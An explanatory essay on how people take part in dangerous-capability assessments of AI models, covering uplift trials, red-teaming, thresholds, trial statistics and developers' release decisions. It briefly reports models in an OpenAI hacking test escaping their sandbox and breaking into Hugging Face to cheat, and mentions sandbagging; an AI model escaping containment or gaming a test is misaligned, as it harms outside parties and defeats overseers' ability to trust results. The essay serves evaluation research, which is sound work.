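# Human review in assessing whether an AI model's capabilities are dangerous

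## Dangerous-capability assessments and the people in them

In a dangerous-capability assessment, AI developers, governments and outside testers find out whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause very severe harm. The models are mostly large language models, general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Assessors worry mainly that a model could help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, that it could carry out or speed up serious cyberattacks, and that it could act dangerously on its own. Developers usually do most of this work before release, while they can still add safeguards or hold the model back.

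Many impressive abilities are harmless. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a working test in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*: a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger therefore depends partly on who is using the model and what they already have. A model that explains uranium enrichment changes very little for an ordinary person, who would still need centrifuges and uranium. The same explanations could matter a good deal to a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

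### How an assessment runs

An assessment starts with a scenario of harm. Specialists write down who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, what steps would achieve it, and where someone without the model would probably get stuck. Testers use those sticking points to decide what to test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives an example. If experts think that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is what stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers need to find out whether the model can get novices through laboratory procedures.

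Next, the developer sets a threshold, a level of capability at which it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it applies in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type.

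*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute tested models in its first year or so. Automated tests are fixed sets of questions or tasks that run, and are mostly scored, without people. In the hacking version, known as capture the flag, the model gets a set of tools and has to find a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model freely, as an adversary would. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the usual resources, such as internet search. The institute planned to run automated tests in a few days and to move on to full red-teaming and human trials, which take several weeks, only if something looked worrying. A developer may use all three methods on a model near the frontier. For biology alone, Anthropic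 put an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, through expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and a set of automated tests.

These results mean little unless the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. This includes rewriting prompts, attaching tools, allowing more computing time, training the model further on the kind of task at hand, and removing the safeguards that make it refuse. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". By that definition, a failed attempt is weak evidence of inability, because the model may have refused, had a broken tool, or deliberately underperformed, which testers call sandbagging. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several biology tests, so for those tests Anthropic used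 an earlier version without the safeguards, which still occasionally refused. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune it on the same tasks they later score. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

Someone then has to judge what the results mean for the scenario, and comparing scores with a threshold isn't enough. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had marked anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology quiz on which human experts average about 0.22. Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence that the model had passed CB-1, but treated it as having passed to be safe. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement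 and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

The last step is the release decision. Anthropic released the model for general use with blocks on high-risk biology and hacking tasks, and offered vetted users a version with looser blocks.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Its affordances are the circumstances of its use, such as the tools it can reach or the way its developer releases it, that affect what harm its capabilities can do. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists all three separately as sources of risk. It classes skill at hacking as a capability, a tendency to deceive as a propensity, and access to tools as an affordance.

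Testers can easily mistake a model's propensities for its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a model that has strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A tester who reads that failure as inability has measured a propensity and recorded it as a capability. Developers have begun to separate the two in their own reports. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, compares virology scores with a human expert baseline and reports a test of honesty separately, under propensities.

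The same score can indicate different levels of danger depending on a model's affordances. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download the model and train it to stop refusing requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training, and placing it over the threshold at a lower measured capability than a model that stays on its developer's servers. Tools and permissions also matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several middling abilities can add up to effective action in the right set-up, and that an excellent score on a reasoning test doesn't establish that a model can plan or use tools reliably.

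### Six jobs for people

"Human review" loosely refers to any part of an assessment in which a person's work or judgement affects the result. It covers at least six jobs, each done to answer a different question.

| Job | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Prober | What can a skilled adversary get the model to do? |
| Trial participant | How much better do people do the task with the model than without it? |
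| Grader | How good is the work that the model, or a person using it, produced? |
| Helper | When the model got stuck, had it reached a real limit or an obstacle that anyone could clear? |
| Supervisor | Is the test run staying within its bounds? |
| Decision-maker | Given the evidence, should the model go ahead, and with which safeguards? |

Probers and participants can look identical, since both sit at a keyboard typing requests to a model. A prober looks for the worst thing the model will do, and usually nobody measures how the prober would have done without the model. Studies with participants are designed to make that comparison. People who do the task without the model also count as participants, because their results supply the baseline. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that most evaluations use people as outside judges to measure the model,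 and rarely as users whose own abilities it might change.

One person can hold two roles in an assessment, but whether that's a good idea depends on the roles. In a planning exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans. In the red-teaming of the same model, the experts who probed it also rated the scenarios they had developed with it. Two of the chemists judged the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale of four. It's hard to tell whether such scores reflect the model's capabilities or the experts' luck in probing it. Language models can also do the grading. The AI Security Institute had them mark open-ended answers against rubrics that experts wrote, and used human experts' scores to calibrate them.

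The helper is the least familiar of the six. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to separate easily fixable problems, such as a poor prompt or a faulty tool, from constraints that would really stop an attacker. Signatories of the EU Code promise their testers enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower a model's scores. A helper can restart a crashed tool without compromising the test, but one who hints at the answer is doing part of the model's work.

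In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Supervisors therefore need to protect both the outside world and the validity of the test score.

The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who keep decision-makers separate from testers so that the people judging the evidence don't feel the pressure of a launch date. For this to work, the decision-maker needs the authority to stop a launch and has to answer for the risk that remains.

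### An invented cyber assessment

Imagine a developer called Larkfield with a new model to release. Its security specialists write a scenario in which a small criminal gang with ordinary computer skills wants to shut down a regional water company. They think the gang could already buy stolen passwords and take over an office computer, but could not get from there to the machines that run the pumps. So Larkfield sets its threshold at that step. If the model can take a moderately skilled group from the office network to the pump controls, Larkfield will treat the model's hacking ability as dangerous.

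In the first stage, automated testing, the model solves 31 of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Its predecessor solved 12, so Larkfield looks more closely. It builds a copy of a water company's network and has the model attack it with a full set of tools. The model stops at step six of nine. An engineer, the helper, reads the log, finds that a scanning tool has been returning blank pages, and repairs it. The model then reaches step eight, where it keeps trying the same wrong approach. She doesn't intervene this time, because nothing in the test caused the failure.

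Meanwhile a colleague, the supervisor, watches the network traffic. He stops one run when the model starts to contact an address outside the copy network. He closes the gap and throws out the run, because nobody can tell what the model might have picked up from outside.

Two professional hackers now spend a week as probers. They find that the model produces a working route past step eight when they give it the problem in stages. This shows what experts can get out of the model, but the scenario involves a gang with ordinary skills. So Larkfield recruits 24 computing graduates as trial participants, gives half of them the model and leaves the other half with web search. Each writes an attack plan for the copy network. Three outside specialists, the graders, mark the plans without knowing who had the model. They judge that seven of the twelve plans written with the model would work, compared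 with two of the twelve written without it.

The evidence then goes to the decision-makers, a release committee whose members ran none of the tests. The model fails the last steps on its own, succeeds with expert coaching, and seems to help people of middling skill, though the trial was too small to settle the size of the effect. The committee treats the threshold as crossed, blocks hacking requests for the general public and opens the full model only to vetted defenders. A different committee could have asked for a bigger trial first. But either committee would have read that the model fails at step six if the helper hadn't been involved, and would have had no direct evidence about the gang without the trial participants.

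### The other "human in the loop"

Outside this field, "human in the loop" usually means a person who watches, approves or can overrule a deployed AI system. Musheno uses the phrase this way for military systems, where US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. When the Frontier Model Forum writes that red-teaming and uplift studies need human expertise "in the loop", it means that experts should take part in the testing.

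Human involvement in an assessment is easy to confuse with human oversight of a model in use. People in an assessment help to find out what the model can do, whereas oversight in use is meant to limit what it does afterwards. The EU Code therefore lists the level of human oversight among the affordances, as does CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, in its summary of the Code. The supervisor of a test run comes closest to doing both jobs, since that person also watches a live model, but the supervision ends when the test does. A developer's promise that a person will approve every action its model takes describes a condition of use. It does not show that anyone competent has examined the model's capabilities, and the person approving the actions may be the attacker. Whether such oversight makes a capability any less dangerous is a separate question.

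People who think about assessments proper disagree about which of the six jobs should carry the most weight. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that tests must measure what people can do with the model, which makes trial participants central. Others think experts should probe the model, weigh all the evidence and reach the verdict. A third group would rely mainly on automated tests, with people checking that the tests work. The three groups disagree about whether a model's performance alone predicts what people could do with it, and how far to trust an expert who disagrees with a test score. They also disagree about whether people bring out more or less of a model's capability, and whether slow human methods can keep pace with new models.

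## The view that tests must measure what people can do with the model

People who put trial participants at the centre of an assessment start from the fact that misuse depends on a person, who has to want the pathogen, obtain the materials and get through the laboratory work. That person already has a search engine, textbooks and perhaps a friend who knows some biology. A new model makes misuse more dangerous only if it gets such a person further than they would have got without it. On this view, an assessment of misuse must measure that difference, which is called uplift.

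Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT argue that assessors should ask whether a model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do, rather than whether it ever produces dangerous content. These questions can have different answers. A model might recite a dangerous protocol that has been in university libraries for decades without increasing the harm anyone can do. Another might reveal nothing secret but still help a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. Anthropic raises this concern about novices in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It points out that the internet is full of contradictory information, and that a website can't help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

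Developers' own safety policies partly accept this view. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to identify whether models "significantly help" people deploy weapons. Both phrases describe a comparison between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it, and a score for the model alone is not enough to make that comparison.

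The same researchers charge that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody finds out whether a user could act on it. Red-team reports also usually lack a comparison group, so readers can't tell what a motivated person could have done with web search. Assessments based on expert judgement can lack this comparison too. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British institute and the security firm Trail of Bits studied whether language models make it easier for a novice to carry out a cyberattack. Specialists split an attack into separate tasks and compared models' performance on each with that of experts. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. It also disclosed that it had no baseline for people working without a model.

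This criticism is fair, but it applies only to misuse. Nobody was misusing the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example. As models carry out more of an attack by themselves, the attacker has less to do beyond typing the request, so a trial with human participants measures little more than what the model can do alone.

### Difference and ratio

Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed at a task without the model, and p₁ the share who succeed with it. Researchers can express uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ / p₀. In Larkfield's invented trial, two of twelve plans were workable without the model and seven of twelve were workable with it, which gives a difference of 42 percentage points and a ratio of 3.5.

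The two measures can give opposite impressions:

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| Trained biologists | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 |

The model helps novices far more when measured by the ratio, but it helps the biologists ten times as much when measured by the difference. Which group should worry an assessor more depends on how many people in each would try. If 10,000 novices and 20 biologists tried, the model would add 300 successes among the novices and six among the biologists. With 1,000 novices and 200 biologists, it would add 30 and 60.

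Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they call U, because it has no units and so can be compared across very different tasks. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model needs the highest level of scrutiny. But the ratio is least stable when it is highest, because few or no people in the comparison group have succeeded. If none of 20 people in that group succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The ratio also means less when graders award marks for a written plan, since a plan with twice the marks isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

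In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That ratio alone could describe a rise in accuracy from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 83%. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the two accuracy rates, p₀ and p₁, from which anyone can calculate both measures.

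### How an uplift trial works

Guidance on running these trials is recent. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, covers uplift studies from design to documentation and borrows practices from fields such as statistics, psychology, economics and biology. RAND wrote it partly for developers who have to evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines. The best source on the practical difficulties is *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 16 people who have experience of running such studies.

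Researchers can't recruit real attackers for these trials, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ from an attacker's. They can at least choose participants whose skill level matches the threat scenario. A trial with novices is relevant to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold but gives little evidence about the specialist-level CB-2.

The comparison group should have whatever an attacker would have without the model, which usually means the internet. Taking away web search as well would inflate the measured uplift. But AI now comes built into everyday software, so it's getting harder to say what "without the model" means. Participants in the comparison group can also cheat easily. One of Paskov's interviewees observed that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug unless the researchers supply it, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot.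 Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to cheating.

Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the model does the task with no person involved. If the model does as well alone as with a user, the participants may only have been passing on its answers.

Researchers then assign people to the groups at random. If participants could choose, the more motivated and technical ones might pick the model, and their skill would look like uplift. Chance can still produce uneven groups in a small trial, so Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring people's subject knowledge and experience with AI beforehand, and randomising separately within each level. They would also keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, including people who ignored the model or broke the rules. This is hard to reconcile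 with an amnesty meant to let researchers exclude cheats, but it's safer because exclusions can undo the balance that random assignment created. The model also has to stay the same throughout the trial. One interviewee found that a public model had begun refusing many more requests after an update.

Asking participants to build a weapon would be unethical, so they do harmless tasks that call for similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial whose tasks modelled part of the process for building a virus from a DNA copy. The weakest part of this design is probably the assumption that success at the stand-in predicts success at the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on 18 features, such as the expertise and materials they need, and using the ratings to calculate how similar the tasks are. In their worked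 example, a protocol for making a harmless protein stands in for a plan to acquire dangerous biological materials, and the formula gives an 88% chance that it is a valid substitute. The numbers are only illustrative, and with the same constants a stand-in with no similarity would get 68%. A bigger problem is that fully validating a stand-in requires measuring how much the model helps people do the dangerous task, which the stand-in was supposed to avoid.

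Participants also need practice with the model. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A determined attacker could spend six months learning. If only the group with the model gets lessons, though, researchers can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the lessons. Giving both groups the same amount of instruction, each in the tools it will use, would be fairer. The AI Security Institute did something close to this in a trial of harmless workplace tasks, where 500 participants got a short tutorial on the platform and the tools available to them.

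Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and may try harder if they expect it to help, but the graders needn't know who had one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state who the graders were, whether they graded blind and how closely they agreed. Outside graders also reduce the developer's influence over the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic had recruited participants through two contractors and had the consultancy Deloitte grade their plans.

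Finally, researchers should register their main outcome and analysis before they collect data. Otherwise a team with eight measures of success can report only the two that favor its conclusion. Publishing the details of a weapons-related trial could be dangerous, so Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to run secure registries and review the methods in advance.

### How many people a trial needs

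Suppose that 5% of people would succeed without the model, and researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They must choose a significance level, the chance of finding an effect when there is none, and a power, the chance of detecting the effect if it's real. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)²

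The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and to 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much the results would vary by chance. The last bracket is the difference the researchers want to detect, and because the formula squares it, small effects require very large trials. Here n is just over 137, so the trial needs 138 people per group, or 276 in all. The median study Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total.

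Vaccaro and colleagues think 80% power is too low for safety work, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They ask for 95%, which raises the required sample to 228 participants per group. Kelly and colleagues worry more about false alarms, which could set bad precedents in a young field. They want a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which requires 233 participants per group at 80% power. The two proposals therefore need almost the same sample size but guard against opposite mistakes. For a release decision, Vaccaro and colleagues seem to have the better argument, since a miss could lead to a catastrophe, while a false alarm usually leads to some unnecessary safeguards.

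They also suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. The number of people needed still depends on the starting rate. At 95% power, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 77 people per group, while detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 467.

Not everyone thinks such numbers are realistic. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that most studies in real laboratories will be too small for conventional statistics, and that researchers should combine their figures with observations of what participants did.

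### What a null result leaves open

A null result means only that the researchers didn't find a statistically significant difference. The model may still have had an effect. Larkfield's own trial would count as null by the usual convention, even though the model's users succeeded three and a half times as often as the control group. If the model had no effect, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 9% of the time, which is above the 5% cut-off.

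Real trials have often been small. Vaccaro and colleagues list an OpenAI study with 25 people per condition and an Anthropic one with eight. With 25 people in each group, a trial would have at best about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. If one person succeeded without the model and four succeeded with it, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant, and the data would be compatible with anything from a slight loss of ability to a gain of about 30 percentage points.

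To support a claim of safety, researchers need to show that any uplift is smaller than a limit they set beforehand. This is called equivalence testing. If they decide that a rise of five points is tolerable, the whole range of plausible effects has to fall below five points, which almost never happens in a small trial.

Even a large trial can be uninformative if the task is too hard or too easy. In the virus-related laboratory trial, success rates were low in both groups, which limited what researchers could conclude from the main outcome. Anthropic had the opposite problem in a 2024 pilot with eight people, where everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

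A convincing null result also applies only to the route the researchers tested, and one of Paskov's interviewees warned that an attacker may have several others. The same person complained that people fail to distinguish between how well users do with AI today and how well they might do a few years after a model's release, once they have become much better at using it. A trial run before release can measure only how well users do today.

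### The dispute over what "uplift" means

Kelly and colleagues complain that leading organisations define uplift in contradictory ways. RAND includes any improvement in human performance from access to AI, so a programmer who finishes sooner has received uplift. The British institute's 2024 definition covers how much AI helps bad actors carry out harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Kelly and colleagues say Anthropic uses the word mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and doesn't define how to measure it.

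RAND and the British institute disagree less than this suggests. Both compare people who have AI with people who don't, but they differ over which people and tasks to include. The institute has since used the same kind of trial for ordinary office work. The criticism of Anthropic rests on an early 2025 document. Later that year, the company described a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude as well. This method measures uplift but doesn't establish how much uplift is "significant".

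Kelly and colleagues would rather replace "uplift", which assumes that AI helps, with "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. The British institute warned in 2024, for example, that models were often wrong and might make a novice less capable. Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to name the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison each time. This is clumsier, but it would prevent readers from taking a result about office workers as evidence about terrorists.

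A threshold's wording can also decide whether a model crosses it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but holds that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the new wording, even a large, well-run trial that found substantial uplift wouldn't settle whether a model meets the threshold, because someone would still have to judge whether the model could do the missing expert's job.

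## The view that experts should reach the verdict

If the question is whether a model could do the job of an expert someone lacks, the obvious person to ask is an expert. People who hold this view would have experts probe the model, read all the results of the tests and trials, and decide whether the evidence shows a dangerous capability. They would still use test scores, but they don't think a score can be the verdict.

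A fixed test covers only the dangers its writers thought of. If a model could attack a water company by a route that no question mentions, its score would not show it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. These companies test for the dangers already on their lists, such as weapons and hacking, and Stelling and colleagues treat open-ended red-teaming as the way to find the others.

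Fixed tests also saturate, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers then write harder questions, which also saturate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives the example of a test of troubleshooting and the practical biology that people usually learn by working in a lab. By August 2025, the best models, including some that anyone could download, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A model with that score might be nearly as useful in a laboratory as an expert, or it might just be good at the test.

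Specialists are better placed to judge whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, because a real plot involves many steps and they know which ones usually fail. A virologist reading a model's protocol may notice that it omits something nobody writes down, such as how a culture looks the day before it dies. A hacker who sees the model do something odd can set aside the test plan and investigate. And when the evidence conflicts, as it did for Mythos 5.1, which had high virology scores but poor strategic judgement, someone has to decide which finding matters more for the scenario, since there is no formula for weighing them.

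Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that today's tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Krueger doesn't expect money to fix this in the foreseeable future. This is a good argument against treating a low score as proof of safety, but it also applies to experts' verdicts. A specialist who spends a week trying and failing to get anything dangerous out of a model hasn't shown that the model can't produce it. At most, the specialist can explain why the model failed and whether an attacker would fail in the same way, and other specialists can check that explanation.

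### How expert red-teaming runs

Developers recruit experts to match the scenario being tested, seeking virologists and chemists for weapons scenarios and professional hackers for cyberattacks. Besides knowing the subject, a good prober has to be persistent with a chatbot and know what it can do with the right tools.

Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and developers often test several versions, or snapshots. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check that covered two partly trained snapshots, the final one, and a "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual tendency to refuse. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests on these snapshots. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched them for refusals and deliberate underperformance, and a researcher then manually reviewed the flagged records.

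A prober's results show only what the model will do for someone who spends that much time on it, and a state weapons programme would keep trying for longer. Probers normally save their exchanges with the model and note which of its mistakes an attacker would catch and which would make the plan fail. Without these notes, people who read the results later can't tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounded dangerous. Someone then rates the findings. In the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, the probers did this themselves, and their ratings of how much the model helped differed widely.

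Anthropic also ran a more structured exercise, with separate graders, for its newest model. The company released the model in November 2026 as Mythos 5.2 and as Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Each team worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants. Graders scored the teams' reports and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main results.

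The graders estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new or important. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing world-leading specialists.

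This is the best recent example of what experts add. A quiz would probably have measured the model's knowledge of the literature but not its bad judgement. But the exercise has the weakness that Vaccaro and colleagues complain about. The 15 days and the 27 participants are both guesses about what would have happened without the model, and the published results mention no group that actually worked without it. The teams also had significant problems with Anthropic's products and tools, which the company says were not necessarily caused by the model. A patient attacker might fix those problems, so the low feasibility scores could understate what the model can do.

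Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. The question is fair because if every model does modestly better than the last and experts compare each one with its predecessor, they may never see a result that looks like a reason to stop. Anthropic could reduce this risk by writing down beforehand what kind of report, with what feasibility score, would count as reaching CB-2. Experts could still overrule that standard, provided they explained why.

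### Who decides

At Anthropic, specialists document their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision, according to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a user-made summary of material about the models. The evidence comes from automated tests, uplift trials, outside red-teaming and outside experts' assessments. The company looks at trends across snapshots and at the version it plans to release. It can judge the overall risk low even when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, if the safeguards are good enough.

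Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI sets scores on its automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow up with slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

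Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses tests as an early warning, with "alert thresholds" that a model should reach some time before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan for approval by internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. All three companies therefore use scores mainly to decide when people should look more closely, and leave the verdict to people.

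Outsiders often can't tell who reaches the verdict. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Across all 65 criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores are for written commitments, so a company could be doing better in practice. The researchers accept that some vagueness may be pragmatic while the science is so unsettled. But anyone who wants experts to reach the verdict should be more concerned than most about this vagueness, because a judgement is hard to evaluate without knowing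 who made it and what would have changed their mind.

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes." He says the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides whether the new model feels like it has crossed a line. He adds that this produces good decisions most of the time.

### Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic had to rely on this kind of judgement for its threshold on AI research. The worry is that a model that can do such research could speed up the development of more powerful models faster than anyone can learn to make them safe. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level (L4) researcher at Anthropic. Most of its automated tests of autonomy had saturated, so it based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The fullest public account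 is *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions.

Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five to clarify their answers. It reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

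That wasn't quite right, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true. But METR (2026) objected in its original review that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one person who hadn't answered.

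The 50% cutoff is a bigger problem than the miscount. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked the lowest box and the result would have been unanimous, though hardly anyone would find a 40% chance of crossing a danger threshold reassuring. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

Other features of the survey could have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told respondents at the top that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and headed the crucial table with a phrase about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so someone who answered "unlikely" because they had wrongly imagined a harder threshold would have had no prompt to reconsider. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had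 put much pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of those conversations. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, given its earlier research on software developers.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument because, as METR pointed out, AI could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the research would not be fully automated, but the danger Anthropic had in mind could still arise.

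METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own test results and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Those months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but no developer can have such evidence before a release, when it needs to decide.

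The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports another internal survey of Anthropic's staff and includes excerpts showing where the model fell short of the company's own researchers and engineers. The excerpts are arguably more useful than the survey, because another expert can read a mistake and judge how serious it is. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic also surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. Doubts about such estimates are common, and in a separate survey by METR (2026), METR's own staff, who knew the research on this, reported smaller gains than any other group.

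Anthropic's threshold is now AI doubling the speed of progress in AI, so staff estimates of their own output have to be converted into estimates of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that if AI really let people do their work four times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, because progress depends on more than labour. By that conversion, even the staff's own estimate would put the company slightly below the threshold. The paper also considers a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

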